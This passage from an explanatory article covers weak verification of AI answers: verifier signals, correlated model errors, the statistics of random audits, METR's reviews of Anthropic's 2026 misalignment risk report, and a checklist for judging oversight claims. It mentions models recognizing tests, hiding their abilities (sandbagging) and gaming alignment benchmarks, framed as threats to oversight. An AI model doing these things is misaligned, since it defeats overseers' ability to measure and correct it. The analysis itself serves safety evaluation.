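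A model's own uncertainty can't reveal a mistake it is sure about. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the verifier's surprise predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's uncertainty. The next table compares ways of using the verifier, with results averaged over model pairs in which the verifier was at least five points more accurate than the model it checked.

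| Signal from the verifier | MMLU | Trivia with a passage | Trivia without a passage | School math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It says whether the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Its surprise at the answer | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Its general uncertainty while reading the answer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Its own answer is different | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Asking the verifier whether an answer was correct was close to useless with these models, which had at most 8 billion parameters. Having it answer the question independently worked best but took more compute. That result depends heavily on the verifier being better at the task. On school math, for example, one verifier was right 90% of the time and the model it checked only 37%, so when their answers differed, the model's was usually wrong.

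On MMLU, a verifier of the same size but from another family worked as well as a much stronger one. On trivia questions that came with a passage, stronger verifiers did better. For one pair of models on this task whose accuracies differed by only one point, the AUROC of the surprise signal fell to 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

Gorbett and Jana did not test verifiers weaker than the model, the case that matters most when answers are hard to check. A weaker verifier may disagree with the model because it lacks knowledge the model has. Disagreement is then a reason to investigate, but agreement would be a bad training reward, because the model could earn it by copying the verifier's mistakes.

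### When models share errors

Agreement is also weaker evidence that an answer is right if models make the same mistakes, even though shared mistakes make them agree more often. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they will agree on about 820 questions and both be wrong on 10 of those, or 1.2%. If half of each model's errors are shared, they will agree on 900 and both be wrong on 50 of those, or 5.6%.

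Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure of similarity that allows for this. It is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two models with these accuracies would reach if their errors were unrelated. With four options and two models that are 80% accurate, both would be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 85% of questions, their similarity is about 0.57. The full version uses the probabilities the models give to every option, instead of only their final choices.

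Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Weak-to-strong training also produced larger gains when the student and supervisor knew different things. More capable models made more similar mistakes, so the problem may get worse as developers rely more on AI reviewers.

A team can measure this similarity only on questions with known answers, and it may be greater on other questions. The team should still prefer a verifier from another developer with different training data, because two copies of one model with different instructions are a poor substitute for two independent reviewers.

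### Auditing a random sample

Some answers are too expensive to check except in small numbers, and others can be checked only later. Suppose a model has answered 20,000 questions about drug combinations. The team picks 300 of the answers at random, and two specialists spend a day on each, without seeing each other's conclusions, and find no errors.

If the model's true error rate is p, the chance of a clean audit is

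(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If a team checks 300 randomly chosen answers out of 20,000 and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the model's error rate is below about 1%. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and at higher error rates it would be even lower. Up to about 200 of the 20,000 answers could still be wrong. When an audit finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, so getting it below 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks.

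The sample has to be random, and the team should draw it after the model has answered, so that neither the model nor its developers can prepare for those questions. Rare cases need a separate sample. If 1% of the questions are hard and the model gets half of those wrong and all the others right, its overall error rate is 0.5%. An audit of 300 questions will include about three hard ones, and it will find no errors 22% of the time.

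Repeated audits can mislead. If a team audits 20 versions of a model on separate samples of 300 answers, and each version is wrong 1% of the time, there is about a 63% chance that at least one version passes with no errors. The version the team chooses therefore needs a new audit.

This arithmetic doesn't help if the specialists make the same mistakes as the model. An audit counts only the errors that the specialists notice. If they notice one in five, a clean audit of 300 answers puts an upper bound of about 5% on the true error rate, not 1%. If a standard reference work wrongly lists a combination as safe and every specialist trusts it, they will approve every answer that repeats the mistake. The audit would then be clean even if those answers made up 10% of the total and the specialists checked all 20,000.

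The team can plant known errors among the answers and count how many the specialists catch, but this tests only for errors that somebody has thought of. Evidence that doesn't depend on the specialists' training is better. For drug combinations, the team could wait and compare the answers with what happened to patients. For a safety claim about a powerful model, there may be no such outcome, or it may come too late.

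### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviewers already face this problem. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that misalignment in its models poses a low risk of catastrophic harm. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's previous rating was "very low". It also points to a disclosure about a separate risk, from chemical and biological weapons. In that case, a safeguard failed silently because Anthropic's classifiers had a gap that it overlooked for eleven months.

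The misalignment rating rests partly on the claim that severe, pervasive, undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely. There is no answer key for this claim, so Anthropic supports it with its experience with earlier models and adversarially designed training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. The report also includes a review by Claude, which could share blind spots with the models being assessed.

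In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

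The reviewers accepted the conclusion but not much of the argument for it. Limited capability is easier to test than good intentions, although a model that hid its abilities could defeat those tests too. An argument based on limited capability will also stop applying as models improve, so a more capable model would need better evidence about alignment to get the same rating, even if every test gave the same result as before.

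Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

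In March, before these reviews, METR (2026) had already disagreed with Anthropic, mainly about how much the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 could detect, given that the model might know it was being tested. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits together, because each has shortcomings. Using several methods is better than using one, as long as they don't all fail for the same reason, such as the model recognizing that it is being watched.

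### A checklist for a claimed success

Someone judging a claim that a method works on hard-to-check cases can ask these questions in order. The first few need only a careful reading of the results, and the later ones may need new experiments.

1. **Who knew the correct answers?** If nobody did, the claim can't include an accuracy figure, and agreement or approval is not a substitute for one.
2. **What were the separate accuracies?** Look for the overseers alone, the model with good prompting but no new training, the trained model, and a model trained on ground truth. A ratio such as PGR can hide a tiny gain.
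3. **How did the model do where its overseers were wrong?** High overall accuracy with poor results on these questions suggests that it learned their opinions.
4. **Where did correct labels enter the process?** Check how the team chose the settings, the layer, the direction of a probe and the time to stop training. A team without those labels may get worse results.
5. **How many versions did the team try on the same test cases?** After many attempts, only a result on new cases counts for much.
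6. **Does the test data resemble the real data?** It should include people's mistaken opinions, realistic proportions of rare cases, and questions with no answer.
7. **Does the method work elsewhere?** Look for results on another task and a larger model, since the method that Anthropic took from its automated study to a production model gave no clear gain there.
8. **What would reveal a failure?** Look for low confidence on unanswerable questions and a verifier whose errors differ from the model's. If the only sign would be the harm itself, treat the method as untested for that use.
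9. **Has anyone audited a random sample of the real cases?** Ask how many checks covered the hard ones, how many planted errors the experts caught, and whether any evidence came from outside their field's shared assumptions.
10. **How much harm could the remaining errors do?** An error rate of up to 1% may be acceptable for suggestions that a person will review, but not for a decision that nobody can reverse.
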